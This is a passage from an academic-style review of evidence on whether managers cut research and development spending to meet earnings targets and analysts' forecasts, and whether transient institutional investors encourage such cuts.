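Roychowdhury's better reply is that the gap varies with managers' motive to manipulate earnings. Among small-profit companies, those with debt had lower abnormal spending than those without, as one would expect if managers feared breaking loan conditions. Companies with more institutional shareholders showed less sign of manipulation, which he considers hard to explain if low spending was the right response to their circumstances. But he found no link with the amount of debt, which he argues is a poor guide to how strict the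 loan conditions are.

Other researchers have widely adopted his measures but done little to check them. In *Methodological Issues in Real Earnings Management*, Yazdifar, Hesarzadeh and colleagues counted 158 articles on earnings management in five leading accounting journals between 2008 and 2020. Measures of specific real activities, such as abnormal spending, were the second most common method, at 15%. Yazdifar and colleagues also object to the common practice of adding several of these measures into a single score, which they say can mislead and lose information.

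### Sorting companies by the profit they report

Companies that spend less for any reason, such as a failed project, also report more profit, so some of them report a very small profit even though their managers were not trying to avoid a loss. Baber, Fairfield and Haggard avoid some of this difficulty by starting with companies whose research spending threatens their profit, whether or not they go on to report one.

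Sorting alone should make spending decline gradually as profit rises, with no unusual drop at zero. Roychowdhury therefore divided the companies near zero into 30 bands and plotted average abnormal spending in each. The small-profit band had the second-lowest spending of the 30, which fits a deliberate effort to avoid losses better than it fits a gradual decline. However, the band with the lowest spending was on the loss side. Two loss-making bands also had significantly low spending, one with losses of 0.5% to 1% of assets and the other with losses of 2.5% to 3%. An effort to avoid losses could explain the low spending at those companies only if the effort failed.

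Siriviriyakul (2013), in *Re-Examining Real Earnings Management to Avoid Losses*, repeated Roychowdhury's tests and reached a different conclusion. Signs of manipulation were no more common among small-profit companies than among companies in nearby profit bands. Abnormal spending also tended to persist at a company from year to year, but small profits did not. If managers had cut spending to avoid a loss, spending should have recovered once the danger passed. Lasting differences between companies, which the formula omits, are a better explanation.

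Siriviriyakul traced the apparent gap to companies with very large profits or losses, whose residuals are persistently unusual. Roychowdhury's formula forces the residuals in each industry and year to average zero. So if companies at the extremes spend far more than predicted, as a biotechnology start-up with heavy research and almost no sales might, the companies in between must on average appear to spend too little. Consistent with this, 70% of the gap in discretionary spending disappeared when Roychowdhury dropped the extremes from the comparison. Siriviriyakul also designed new tests for the same setting, and they did not confirm that companies cut spending or otherwise changed their operations to avoid losses.

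The remaining gap of 1.78% of assets is therefore the largest cut that Roychowdhury's study can support, and some of it probably reflects differences in strategy or falling sales. He did not report the comparison with companies near zero for research alone. If the research gap shrank by the same 70%, it would be about 0.25% of assets, or less than $0.4 million at the median small-profit company.

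### The jump after 2002

Durtschi and Easton questioned the jump itself, arguing in 2005 and 2009 that researchers had created it by the way they selected companies and scaled profits to company size. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, replied that Durtschi and Easton had shown only that some research designs hide the jump. A profit band suited to a company worth $10 million is far too narrow for one worth $1 billion. Using wider bands for larger companies, they found a jump in unscaled profits among the largest three-quarters of companies, but the evidence for the smallest quarter was inconclusive. Degiannakis et al. also found the jump, using a statistical test that needs no bands.

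Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson found the jump in virtually every year from 1976 until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but not afterwards. Burgstahler and Chuk consider this further evidence that managers had caused it, because the risks of manipulating earnings changed in 2002, while the selection and scaling that Durtschi and Easton blamed did not. Dechow and colleagues had already noticed the jump at zero shrinking before then, while the one at the analyst consensus grew. So managers may also have come to care less about avoiding a loss and more about meeting forecasts.

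The timing matters for research spending because the Act made it riskier to manipulate the accounts but left managers free to cut budgets. If the Act removed the jump, accounting choices had probably produced much of it. Two other findings count against this explanation. Dechow and colleagues found that companies with small losses used accounting estimates to raise profit about as much as companies with small profits did, so these estimates did not explain why so few companies fell just below zero. Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler studied companies that had to correct their accounts after alleged violations. According to *Earnings Management in the Aftermath of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity Disappearance*, the corrections removed the jumps at the analyst consensus and at last year's profit but not the jump at zero, whose cause remains unsettled.

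The *Aftermath* study also argues that manipulation continued after the jump disappeared. It applies Roychowdhury's formula to 23,524 annual results of US companies from 2002 to 2011. On this measure, discretionary spending was lower than in the rest of the sample by 2.5% of assets at companies with small profits and by 3.6% at companies with small losses. Production costs were high in both groups. The study argues that investors had grown suspicious of companies that narrowly reached a target, so managers facing a larger loss improved their results but stopped just short of zero, where they attracted less attention.

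This is possible, but the managers would be giving up useful spending and still reporting a loss. In the survey by Graham and colleagues, executives who were sure to miss the consensus were about as reluctant to start a good project as those who would miss it only because of the project, which suggests a simpler version of this explanation. Some of the loss-making companies may also have cut spending and fallen short anyway. But if low spending is equally common on both sides of zero, the comparison no longer provides evidence that the target caused it, because companies that make almost no money may just spend less.

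### Testing whether the profit reverses

Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek (2025), in *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management*, write that researchers still largely disagree about how to interpret this kind of evidence. They cite the accounting scholar Ball, who in 2013 attacked the belief that earnings management is widespread. He considered the estimated amounts implausibly large and doubted that academics could use public data to detect distortions that auditors miss with much better information. His objection about size applies directly to the 5.91%, but his point about auditors is less relevant to research cuts, which auditors have little reason to challenge.

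Gerakos and colleagues look at what happens the following year instead of estimating normal spending. They reason that any profit a manager borrows from the future must reduce later profits. In their illustration, a company normally sells $100 of goods, has expenses of $60 and earns $40. One year its sales drop to $90, but its managers still want to report a $40 profit.

| What managers do | Profit that year | Profit next year | Total over five years |
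|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $30 | $40 | $190 |
| Understate bad debts by $10 | $40 | $30 | $190 |
| Cut $10 of advertising | $40 | $25 | $185 |

Understating bad debts only postpones the shortfall. Cutting the advertising costs the company $15 of sales a year later, so the shareholders end up $5 worse off. The understatement shows up the next year as a reversal in the accounting estimates, while the advertising cut shows up as lower cash flow.

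Gerakos and colleagues applied this to annual results from 1973 to 2022. Their suspects were companies whose profit rose slightly although their sales did not grow, so the target was last year's profit instead of zero. They compared 3,268 such results with 19,597 from companies whose profit also rose slightly but whose sales grew. Among the suspects, each extra dollar of profit went with a fall of about 13 cents in profit the next year. Among the companies with growing sales, there was almost no fall. Cash flow accounted for about 8 cents of the difference and accounting items for about 6. They conclude that managers were using both methods.

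The evidence for spending cuts is the less secure part of that conclusion. A cut should reduce the next year's sales. Sales did weaken more at the suspect companies, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Gerakos and colleagues also give three different figures for how much of the manipulation was real: 35% in their introduction, 70% in their discussion of the annual results, and 55% in their best-fitting estimate. The suspect companies were also less profitable to begin with, earning 2.5% of assets on average against 5.7% for the growing companies. Profits at stagnant companies may be less durable for reasons unrelated to earnings targets.

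They compared companies whose quarterly earnings met analysts' consensus forecast or beat it by a cent with companies that missed it by one or two cents. They found signs of accounting changes but none of spending cuts, and suggest that managers can't easily change a company's operations in the last weeks of a quarter. Yet 80% of the executives in Graham and colleagues' survey said that their companies might cut discretionary spending if they seemed likely to miss an earnings target near the end of a quarter.

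Part of the disagreement may come from the kind of spending involved. Gerakos and colleagues assume that a cut hurts the company in the next period, which is reasonable for advertising, but research may take years to pay off. If a company cancels $10 of research and restores the budget a year later, its cash flow is $10 above normal in the first year and back to normal in the second. In their model, second-year cash flow would instead fall at least $10 below normal. A research cut would therefore cause only about half the swing in cash flow that the test is designed to detect, and no immediate loss of sales.

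## Research spending at companies that just meet analysts' forecasts

A company can just beat analysts' forecasts whether it earns a billion dollars or loses money. This makes forecasts a better place to look for research cuts than zero profit, since companies just above or below zero earn almost nothing and may spend little for that reason. Terry combined analysts' forecasts with company accounts for 1990 to 2018, covering 10,664 annual results from 1,685 US companies. Most are large, and in 2018 they did about half of all US research and development. According to Terry's *Supplement to "The Macro Impact of Short-Termism"* (2023), the median company had assets of $1.9 billion, earned $96 million and spent $56 million on research.

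### Narrow hits and narrow misses

Between 2003 and 2018, 26% of annual results met the forecast or beat it by less than 10%, while only 14% missed it by less than 10%. Large misses were more common than large beats, with 13% of results missing the forecast by more than 50% and 8% beating it by more than 50%. So companies avoid narrow misses in particular, rather than simply doing better than analysts expect.

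A manager can avoid a narrow miss by raising profit or by persuading analysts to lower their forecasts. Terry largely rules out the second possibility by using forecasts that analysts published 270 to 370 days before the results, too early for guidance during the year to have changed them. Using such early forecasts also allows for the time managers need to cut a research budget.

### The drop at the forecast

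To see whether research spending changes abruptly at the forecast, Terry fits this equation:

research growth = α + β × E + γ × E × M + δ × M + error

E is the company's profit minus the forecast, divided by its total assets. M is 1 if the company met the forecast and 0 if it missed. For companies that missed, the terms with M are zero, leaving a straight line with slope β that reaches α at the forecast. For companies that met it, the line starts at α + δ and has slope β + γ. The jump at the forecast is therefore δ, the number Terry wants. The slopes account for any gradual relationship between research and profit.

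Terry gives the most weight to companies closest to the forecast and leaves out those far from it. He also subtracts each company's average growth, and then each year's average, from the figures. Because this compares each company with its own usual growth, it largely avoids Siriviriyakul's objection about lasting differences between companies.

| Companies that just met the forecast, relative to those that just missed | Gap | Standard error | Gap as % of a standard deviation |
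|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in research spending | −4.4 points | 1.6 | −17.5 |
| Growth in overheads | −3.5 points | 1.0 | −23.9 |
| Growth in plant spending | −2.0 points | 1.5 | −4.6 |
| Growth in number of patents | −23.0 points | 7.2 | −32.1 |
| Growth in market value of patents | −5.6 points | 3.4 | −13.1 |
| Growth in patents weighted by citations | −1.2 points | 0.6 | −15.5 |
| Pay of chief executives and CFOs | +3.6% | 1.7 | +6.2 |
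| Chance that they leave the next year | −2.8 points | 0.8 | −12.2 |

The gaps in research and overheads are clearly significant at the 5% level, but the gap in plant spending is not. Terry measures plant spending relative to the plant a company already has, so its gap in points isn't comparable with the other two. The last column puts all three on the same scale, and there the plant gap is about a quarter of the research gap, as one would expect from the accounting rules.

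For the median company, 4.4 points less growth in research spending means about $2.5 million less spent on research. The gap in overheads is larger, about $12.5 million, because companies spend far more on overheads than on research alone. Overheads in Terry's data include research, training, advertising and management pay. So research probably accounts for a minority of the dollars managers save, as it did at Roychowdhury's small-profit companies.

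The research estimate also depends on the sample and the forecasts. In a 2017 draft, Terry used forecasts from the middle of the financial year and results from 1983 to 2010. He found a gap of 2.6 points with a standard error of 1.4, which is significant only at the 10% level. The draft and published estimates have the same sign, but both are imprecise. Based on the published figures, the true gap could plausibly be about 1.4 to 7.5 points.

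### Too large a fall in patents

Terry uses patents to check that companies really did less research. The fall in the number of patents is statistically significant, but the falls in their market value and citations are not significant at the 5% level. The 23-point gap in the number of patents is too large for the research cut to explain. Terry estimates elsewhere in the article that a 1% cut in research reduces innovation by about 0.4%, so research growth 4.4 points lower should reduce innovation by about 2%.

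The gap in patent numbers also appears sooner than a research cut would be expected to cause it. Terry's *Supplement* puts it at 9 points after one year, 11 after two, 7 after three (not significant) and 23 after four. US patents typically take about two years from application to grant, so most of those granted within a year must come from research done before the cut. Companies that just meet forecasts may therefore already have had weaker research programmes, or they may have been cutting for some time. The patent results support the view that research at these companies really changed, but they do not reliably show how much damage a single year's cut does.

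The differences in departures and pay help explain why managers would try to meet forecasts. In an average year, 12.3% of chief executives and CFOs left their companies, so a reduction of 2.8 percentage points makes departure almost a quarter less likely. The pay gap doesn't prove that boards reward managers for meeting forecasts, because Terry's measure of pay includes gains from share options. Those gains would increase without any decision by the board if meeting the forecast lifted the share price.

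### Why the gap is not the effect of a target

Managers partly choose whether their company meets the forecast, so the 4.4-point gap does not measure how much forecasts make companies cut research. Terry uses the gap only as evidence that managers are under pressure to meet forecasts, because in his model companies stop bunching just above forecasts if managers lose nothing by missing them.

Suppose 1,000 companies all face the same penalty for missing analysts' forecasts. If their managers can predict profit to the dollar, perhaps 50 see that they will fall slightly short and cut research to land just above the forecast. A researcher then finds a sharp drop in research spending just above the forecast, although the other 950 companies cut nothing. If the managers cannot predict profit well, all 1,000 companies may trim research as a precaution. They then land on either side of the forecast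 by chance, so the researcher finds almost no drop at that point, even though the total cut may be much larger.

Comparing companies that just meet forecasts with those that just miss them removes any cut in research that both have made, so one can't multiply the 4.4-point gap by the number of companies to get the loss to the economy. Terry builds a model of the whole economy instead. When he makes the managers in his simulations less well informed, the gap shrinks, but the loss of economic growth increases.

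### Why a board might want the pressure

In Terry's model, boards choose not to protect managers from the pressure to meet earnings targets, because managers like research too much and would otherwise approve projects that cost more than they return.

If a manager gets nine cents of private satisfaction from each dollar of research, the manager behaves as if that dollar cost 91 cents. The board cannot easily tell good projects from bad ones, but it can cut the manager's pay when profit falls below the forecast. Each extra dollar of research lowers profit by a dollar and slightly raises the chance of a miss. If the board sets the penalty so that this extra risk lowers the manager's expected pay by nine cents, the manager treats research as costing the full dollar and chooses the amount that is best for shareholders. Analysts account for this arrangement in their forecasts, so the company does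 not beat them on average, but the threat of a miss still restrains spending.

In the full model, managers also know things about this year's profit that analysts do not, such as a one-off cost. A manager who sees that profit will fall just short cuts research to make up the difference, however good the projects are. The target therefore reduces the average amount of research, as the board wants, but also causes unwanted cuts at bad times. Managers can also adjust the accounts, though doing so has some downside for them.

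Terry chose values for seven unknown quantities, such as how strongly managers favor research, so that simulated companies would resemble real ones on 12 statistics, including how often companies meet forecasts and how closely research spending follows sales. In the best match, managers value research at about nine cents on the dollar. Boards set a penalty that adds only 2.4 cents, because a harsher one would cause too many badly timed cuts.

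In the simulation, companies just meet forecasts twice as often as they just miss them, close to the 1.8 times in the data. But the correlation between sales growth and research growth is 0.67 in the simulation and only 0.17 in the data.

### What the whole economy loses

Terry then removes the penalty for missing forecasts and lets the simulated economy adjust. Managers now overspend on research, which lowers the average company's value by about 1.25%, or $189 million (the median loss is $34 million).

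The rest of the economy would be better off without the penalty for missing forecasts. New products make later inventions cheaper for everybody, and a company captures only part of what its customers gain, so the amount of research that is best for shareholders is less than the amount that is best for society. Removing the penalty raises annual economic growth by 0.047 percentage points, from 2% to about 2.05%. After five years, output is about a quarter of a percent higher. Households gain as much as they would from a permanent 1.1% increase in consumption.

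Twelve alternative versions of the model give growth effects between 1.8 and 6.0 basis points and welfare effects between 0.4% and 1.5%. The losses are about three times larger when Terry fits the model to companies with high rather than low research budgets. Assuming that private companies feel no pressure makes little difference, because listed companies do about 79% of US business research.

In one variation of the model, projects differ in quality in ways that only managers can see. The growth effect falls by half, to 2.3 basis points, as one would expect if managers cut their worst projects first. Some of the effect remains because companies with better projects have larger research budgets, so they can more easily find the few million dollars they need.

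### The same evidence with the opposite sign

Terry concluded in the 2017 draft that earnings targets reduce company value by about 1%, but in the published article that they raise it by about the same amount. The result reversed because Terry changed the assumption about why managers fear missing a target, not because of new data.

| | 2017 draft | 2023 article |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to managers of missing a forecast | Fixed in advance | Chosen by the board |
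| Managers' taste for research | None in the main model | About 9 cents per dollar |
| Main harm to research | Unstable budgets | Lower budgets and badly timed cuts |
| Effect of targets on company value | −1.0% | +1.25% |
| Effect on annual growth | −6 basis points | −4.7 basis points |
| Effect on household welfare | −0.4% | −1.1% |

In the draft's main model, managers would do what was best for shareholders if nobody penalised them for missing forecasts, so any response to a target left shareholders worse off. Targets reduced the average amount of research by only 0.3% but made it about 23% more variable, as managers cut in bad years and spent heavily in good ones. Terry assumed that each extra dollar of research in a given year produces less than the one before, so a company that alternates between $40 million and $60 million a year would discover less than one that spends a steady $50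 million.

The draft already contained the idea behind the later result. In a separate section, Terry modeled managers who liked running large companies. Removing targets still raised company value if this preference was weak, but lowered it if the preference was strong. In another version, managers were lazy instead, and targets could make them work harder and leave society as a whole better off. Targets lowered growth in every case, by 4 to 9 basis points.

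Whether pressure to meet forecasts raises or lowers company value depends on what one assumes about managers. In Terry's published model, boards penalise misses only to restrain managers who like research too much, so heavy bunching of profits just above forecasts implies that managers like it a great deal. If the penalties come instead from investors who judge a company by its current profit, as in Stein's model, the same bunching implies that shareholders are losing good projects. Terry accepts that some of the pressure probably comes from capital markets, but all twelve alternative versions of his model still assume that managers overspend on research. He cites a long line of work on managers who overspend on plant and acquisitions, but his data do not measure whether they also overspend on research.

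The loss of growth is better supported, since both models produce a loss of about the same size. It still depends on research being worth more to society than to the company that pays for it, a common assumption in the economics of growth.

### Forecasts that shift by accident

Shore (2023), in *Living up to Analyst Expectations*, objects to studies that compare companies on either side of a forecast, because they cover only companies close to the forecast and cannot measure how much profit responds when it changes. Managers may also have influenced the forecast. Shore instead looks for forecasts that changed for reasons unrelated to the company.

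When two brokerages merge and each has an analyst covering the same company, the merged firm often dismisses one of them. If the dismissed analyst was an optimist, the consensus forecast drops, although nothing about the company has changed. Shore first measured how optimistic each analyst usually was, using an average of about 311 forecasts per analyst. He then identified 27 mergers between 1990 and 2020, which affected 1,099 companies in his final sample. The analysts who left had been about as accurate and as optimistic as those who stayed, so the mergers did not systematically remove one type of analyst. When optimists left, the next consensus was lower, as expected.

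Shore used only this accidental part of the change in forecasts to explain the change in profits, and found that profits moved almost one for one with forecasts (1.04, with a 95% range of about 0.5 to 1.6). This is good evidence that forecasts change what companies report. The method does not depend on bunching, and managers' guidance to analysts can't easily account for the result.

But he attributes the whole response to accrual earnings management. When he splits profit into cash flow and accruals, the response is 1.42 for accruals and −0.06 for cash flow. If managers were meeting higher forecasts by cutting research, cash flow should have risen.

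However, the standard error on the cash-flow figure is 0.70, so the true response could be as high as 1.3, enough to explain the entire rise in profits. The response of accounting items is significant only at the 10% level. Shore also tested research spending, overheads and share buybacks directly, and got mixed and imprecise results. He concludes that accounting changes are the main channel, but he cannot rule out changes in real activity. A research cut of the size Terry finds would be hard to detect in estimates this noisy.

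The two studies also use different forecasts. Shore takes the last consensus before the financial year ends, when managers can still revise an estimate of bad debts but have little time to save money on research. Terry's forecasts are almost a year old when the results come out. Gerakos and colleagues used quarterly results and likewise found accounting changes but no spending cuts around the analyst forecast. Managers may well cut research when they see a problem early and adjust the accounts when they see it late, though nobody has tested this by applying both methods to the same companies.

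Shore found that when forecasts rose or fell by accident, profits moved in the same direction, and by about as much either way. He takes this as evidence against Terry's model, in which managers suffer only if they miss, because a manager with an unexpectedly easy target has no need to report less profit. But the manager might still do so to save some profit for a harder year. CFOs surveyed by Dichev and colleagues thought that 40% of earnings management lowered profit. Shore's finding therefore does not settle whether a miss carries a special penalty.

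Shore also built a model that extends Stein's. In this model, removing managers' concern for the current share price raises average EPS by 0.8 of a standard deviation. This is a large gain for shareholders, whereas they lose in Terry's published model. Shore's only direct evidence that investors dislike the behaviour is weak. Among the largest fifth of companies, an accidental rise of one standard deviation in the forecast lowered monthly share returns by 1.8 percentage points, significant only at the 10% level. He found no reliable effect among the other companies.

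### Do the companies do worse afterwards?

If managers cut good projects rather than waste, their companies should eventually suffer. But companies may later restore the research they cut. In Terry's 2017 draft, companies that just met a forecast had lower research growth that year but higher research growth two years later. Some of the damage may therefore come from interrupting projects, and a smaller part from losing them altogether.

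Bhojraj, Hribar and colleagues (2009), in *Making Sense of Cents*, compared companies that had low-quality earnings and just beat analysts' forecasts with companies that had high-quality earnings and just missed them. Low-quality earnings here means profit that managers had probably propped up through accounting choices or spending cuts. Shares in the companies that beat forecasts did better at first, but the pattern reversed over three years.

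The companies that had cut discretionary spending to beat the forecast also issued more shares in the following year, and their insiders sold more. Bhojraj and colleagues infer that the managers knew the higher price would not last. The share issues could instead reflect a shortage of cash, which may lead a company both to cut spending and to sell shares. Insider selling is harder to explain innocently, because executives' sales of their own shares raise no money for the company.

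Gunny (2010), in *The Relation Between Earnings Management Using Real Activities Manipulation and Future Performance*, came to the opposite conclusion. She looked for companies that appeared to have raised profit by methods such as cutting research, cutting overheads or timing the sale of assets. Those that just met a target went on to perform better than companies that hadn't used these methods. On this evidence, the cuts were harmless, or they came from managers who had good reason to expect a strong year ahead.

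Gunny's targets were zero profit and last year's profit, while Bhojraj and colleagues used the analyst forecast. Bhojraj and colleagues also grouped spending cuts with accounting choices, which automatically lower later profit when they reverse. Their comparison group had missed the forecast without using either, so the two groups differed both in whether they met the forecast and in how they reached their profit.

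Beyer, Nabar and Rapley (2018), writing in *Accounting Horizons*, point out that Bhojraj and colleagues also restricted their sample to relatively large companies, whereas Gunny included small ones. They conclude that this explains the conflicting results, because among companies that cut spending to meet a target, only the small ones did better afterwards. The improvement also appeared only at companies that investors had less information about, for example because few analysts followed them.

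Beyer and colleagues interpret this as signalling. Suppose the managers of a little-known company expect high profits next year but can't prove it. They cut spending to reach this year's target, expecting next year's profits to easily cover the cost. Managers with poor prospects could not afford to do the same, so investors can take meeting the target as good news. A large company with many analysts has less need for such a signal, and its cuts are more likely to be opportunistic.

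Later success doesn't show that cutting research was harmless if companies with good prospects are the ones able to cut it. They might have done even better had they kept the research. In Terry's simulations, companies that just meet forecasts have persistently higher revenue and profits afterwards because they were stronger to begin with, even though some of them have cut valuable projects.

Analysts and executives just below the top also appear to regard such steps as harmful to the company. Cheng, Lee and Shevlin (2015) found less real earnings management at companies where the executives just below the top had more influence and were further from retirement, and so were more likely to still be there when the consequences arrived. Lee and Chung (2019) found that analysts lowered their forecasts and recommendations for companies that had barely made a profit and showed signs of having changed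 their operations to do so. Both results depend on estimates of abnormal spending and production, which have the weaknesses that Siriviriyakul identified in Roychowdhury's version.

A few years of profit are also a poor test for research, because research is slow to pay off. A company that cuts its research budget and keeps it low reports higher profit in those years because it has less expense to deduct. The finding that small companies did well after cutting is therefore weaker evidence about research than about the other spending Gunny examined.

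## Investors who trade often and cuts to research

In Stein's model, managers give up more good projects when they care more about today's share price, and some shareholders may give them more reason to care. A fund that replaces most of its holdings every few months is probably more likely to sell over one weak quarter than a pension fund that has held its stake for ten years. Bushee (1998), in *The Influence of Institutional Investors on Myopic R&D Investment Behavior*, tested whether managers cut research more readily when frequent traders own much of the company.

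### Three kinds of institution

Institutional investors are organisations such as mutual funds, pension funds, insurers and bank trust departments. In the United States, those managing more than $100 million of securities must report their holdings every quarter, so researchers can estimate how long each one keeps its shares.

In *Identifying and Attracting the "Right" Investors*, Bushee (2004) sorts institutions by how stable their holdings are and how large their stakes are. He measures stability by how much of its portfolio an institution sells each quarter and how many of its companies it has held continuously for two years. A statistical procedure then groups similar institutions. Transient institutions trade a lot and hold small stakes. Dedicated institutions hold large stakes in a few companies for years. Quasi-indexers also trade little, but they spread their money thinly over many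 companies, much as an index fund does.

| | Numeric Investors (transient) | Berkshire Hathaway (dedicated) | CalPERS (quasi-indexer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of portfolio sold each quarter | 73.7% | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Share of companies held for two years | 25.1% | 75.0% | 98.1% |
| Average stake in a company | 0.4% | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Number of companies held | 501 | 26 | 1,988 |

Between 1983 and 2002, 31% of institutions were transient, 8% were dedicated and 61% were quasi-indexers. An institution's legal form does not predict its type well. For example, 30% of pension funds and endowments were transient, compared with 37% of investment advisers.

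Bushee's 1998 classification also took account of momentum trading, which means buying shares that have recently done well. He later dropped this factor, according to Wharton's *Institutional Investor Classification Data*, his guide to the data he shares with other researchers, so later studies of "transient" institutions cover a slightly different group. Institutions can also change groups between years. When a fund moves into the transient group, transient ownership appears to rise at every company it holds, even if nobody has bought a share. Bushee warns researchers about this and offers a version of the data that keeps each institution in the group it has been in most often.

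### A fall in profit that a research cut could reverse

In the 1998 study, the earnings target is the previous year's profit. Bushee studied only companies that, between 1983 and 1994, were heading for a lower profit but could have avoided it by cutting research.

A numerical example shows the reason for this restriction. Suppose a company earned $50 million before research costs last year, spent $20 million on research and reported a profit of $30 million, ignoring tax. The table gives three possible outcomes for this year.

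| $ million | Small fall | Rise | Large fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit before research costs | 46 | 53 | 25 |
| Profit if research stays at 20 | 26 | 33 | 5 |
| Most the company can spend on research and still report 30 | 16 | 23 | Cannot reach 30 |

After a rise, managers don't need to cut research to match last year's profit. After a large fall, they would miss that target even if they cut all research spending. Cutting research can determine whether they meet the target only after a small fall, so the effect of shareholder pressure should be clearest in those cases. The restriction to small falls also makes the companies more alike, since all of them have had a somewhat disappointing year.

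Among these companies, managers were less likely to cut research when institutions as a whole owned more of the shares. Bushee argues that institutions understand accounts better than most individual investors do. They recognise that profit gained by cutting productive research is bad news, so managers gain little from it.

The result reversed when transient institutions, which have high turnover and trade on momentum, owned a large proportion of a company. A cut was then significantly more likely. Bushee stresses that this happened only where such institutions had "extremely high levels of ownership". Few companies are in that position. In the data for 1985 to 2011 that Cremers, Pareek and Sautner (2017) used in *Short-Term Investors, Long-Term Investments, and Firm Value*, transient institutions owned 9.5% of the average company, and about 14% or less of three companies in four. So even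 if transient owners cause research cuts, Bushee's study is evidence of a problem at only a minority of companies. It also doesn't measure how much research was lost.

### Why managers might fear transient owners

Transient institutions sell when profit disappoints. Ke and Petroni used Bushee's classification to study companies whose run of rising earnings ended. According to Bushee's 2004 article, transient institutions bought heavily during the run and began selling as its end approached, often up to a quarter before the company announced it. Dedicated institutions and quasi-indexers mostly kept their shares. A manager with many transient owners therefore has good reason to expect heavy selling if profit falls.

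In *Do Institutional Investors Prefer Near-Term Earnings Over Long-Run Value?*, Bushee (2001) examined which parts of a company's value attract these institutions. He divided that value into three parts: book value, the extra profit that investors could expect over the next four years, and everything after that. Transient institutions held larger stakes in companies with more of their value in the next four years, and smaller stakes in companies with more of it further off. Bank trust departments had the same preference, which Bushee attributes to their legal duty to make investments that look prudent.

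He then tested whether share prices reflected this preference. Where transient ownership was high, prices gave too much weight to near-term profit and too little to later profit. Trading against this mispricing earned abnormal returns, which became statistically significant after two to three years. High bank ownership had no such effect on prices, perhaps because most banks hold shares for longer.

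If transient owners overpay for near-term profit, a manager can push the share price above the company's true worth for a year or two by cutting research. This differs from Stein's explanation of short-termism, in which investors value companies correctly.

Borochin and Yang (2016), in *The Effects of Institutional Investor Objectives on Firm Valuation and Governance*, also found that companies with more transient owners tended to be overvalued in the following quarter, while those with more dedicated owners tended not to be. When they separated the two traits in Bushee's classification, the effect on valuation came mainly from how thinly institutions spread their money, not from how often they traded. An institution with 500 small holdings may not know much about any of them. Turnover mattered more for measures of how well companies were run.

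### Which came first

Bushee's 2001 results also give a reason to doubt the 1998 ones. Transient institutions prefer companies with little value beyond the next few years. A company that is running out of promising projects fits that description, and it is likely to cut research whoever owns it. Heavy transient ownership and research cuts could therefore occur together even if investors had no influence on managers.

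Restricting the sample to companies with a small fall in profit doesn't solve this problem. All of them could have avoided the fall by cutting research, but their research may not have been equally worth continuing. Ke and Petroni's results make the problem more serious, because investors who can foresee a fall in profit a quarter ahead may also foresee a shrinking research budget.

Selection could equally explain Bushee's reassuring result, because institutions may buy companies that already have steady research programmes instead of making the programmes steady. To separate these explanations, researchers need something that changes a company's shareholders without changing its research prospects.

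### Companies that joined the Russell 2000

Cremers and colleagues used the annual update of the Russell 2000, an index of US companies ranked roughly 1,001 to 3,000 by market value at the end of May. Funds that track the index have to buy shares in the companies that join it, which causes a burst of trading. Luck partly determines whether a company ranks just inside or just outside the top 3,000, and investors learn nothing new about its business from the ranking.

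Cremers and colleagues found that institutions had held each company's shares for 1.3 years on average. When a company joined the index from below, this holding time fell by about 0.2 years, then recovered over the next three years. They then used only the change in holding time that came from joining the index to explain changes in research, profit and share prices. The table compares these estimates with the ordinary correlation across all companies.

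| Effect of shorter holding times | Ordinary correlation (0.69 years shorter) | Using index additions (0.22 years shorter) | The year after, using index additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in research, % of assets | −0.3 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Change in profit, % of assets | +1.0 | +3.2 | −3.9 |
| Chance of beating the analyst consensus, points | +2.8 | +3.3 | −3.6 |
| Ratio of market value to book value | +0.13 | +1.14 | −0.78 |

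The average company spent 4% of its assets on research, so a fall of 0.6% of assets is about 15% of an average research budget. A year later, companies restored almost the same amount, which fits the idea of a temporary cut under temporary pressure. The later rebound in research in Terry's 2017 draft also fits this idea.

The other effects are large enough to call for caution. Profit rose by 3.2% of assets, and the research cut can explain at most a fifth of that. Managers may also have cut other spending or changed accounting estimates. But the growth in profit may have had little to do with new shareholders, because companies usually move up into the index after a year in which their share price has risen, and a rising share price often precedes higher profit. New shareholders may also have had little to do with the change in valuations, since shares that have just risen sharply are more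 likely than others to be overpriced and to fall back.

Cremers and colleagues tried to rule this out by repeating the tests on companies ranked between 2,900 and 3,100 that did not join the index, and found no significant effects. This makes it unlikely that something peculiar to companies of that size produced the original results. The test is less useful for addressing the concern about rising share prices, because the comparison companies were similar in size but their share prices had not necessarily risen as much.

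Average holding time is also an awkward measure of short-term ownership. An index fund that bought its shares last month has held them for one month, even if it will keep them for 20 years. A wave of such purchases would make the average drop and then slowly recover, as it did. Cremers and colleagues recognised this problem and got similar results using share turnover or Bushee's measure of transient ownership instead. Joining the index also raised the number of analysts following a company from about four to six, which could add to earnings pressure. But the extra analysts stayed while the research cuts reversed, so analysts are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

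The final version of *Short-Term Investors, Long-Term Investments, and Firm Value* (Cremers and colleagues, 2020) used a different design. It compared companies whose transient ownership rose a lot when they joined the index with companies where it rose only a little. Because both groups had joined, the comparison removes any effect that index membership has on every newcomer. The paper again found cuts in long-term investment, higher short-term earnings and share-price gains that later reversed. But transient institutions choose which newcomers to buy, so this design reintroduces some of the selection problem.

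Other evidence suggests that investors are harder to fool. Institutional Investor's *New Evidence Shows That Investors See Through Short Termism* describes a study by Tong and Zhang of US companies from 1972 to 2008. Companies that reported a profit only because they had cut research had lower share returns over the five days around the announcement than companies that accepted a loss they could have avoided by cutting. Both findings can be true if investors spot the cuts at some companies and miss them at others. In the working paper by Cremers and colleagues, the temporary price gains occurred only at companies that few analysts followed.

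### Institutions and innovation

Several researchers have found that companies with more institutional shareholders invest more in research. Hansen and Hill (1991), in *Are institutional investors myopic?*, followed 129 companies in four research-intensive industries for ten years and concluded that higher institutional ownership may go with higher research spending. McConnell and Wahal, in *Do Institution Investors Exacerbate Managerial Myopia?* (a 1998 working paper, published in a journal in 2000), argued that institutional shareholders allow managers to invest more in plant and research than individual shareholders would.

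These results agree with Bushee's finding that institutions as a whole discourage research cuts. They don't test his claim about transient institutions, because an average across all institutions could easily hide the opposite effect among transient ones.

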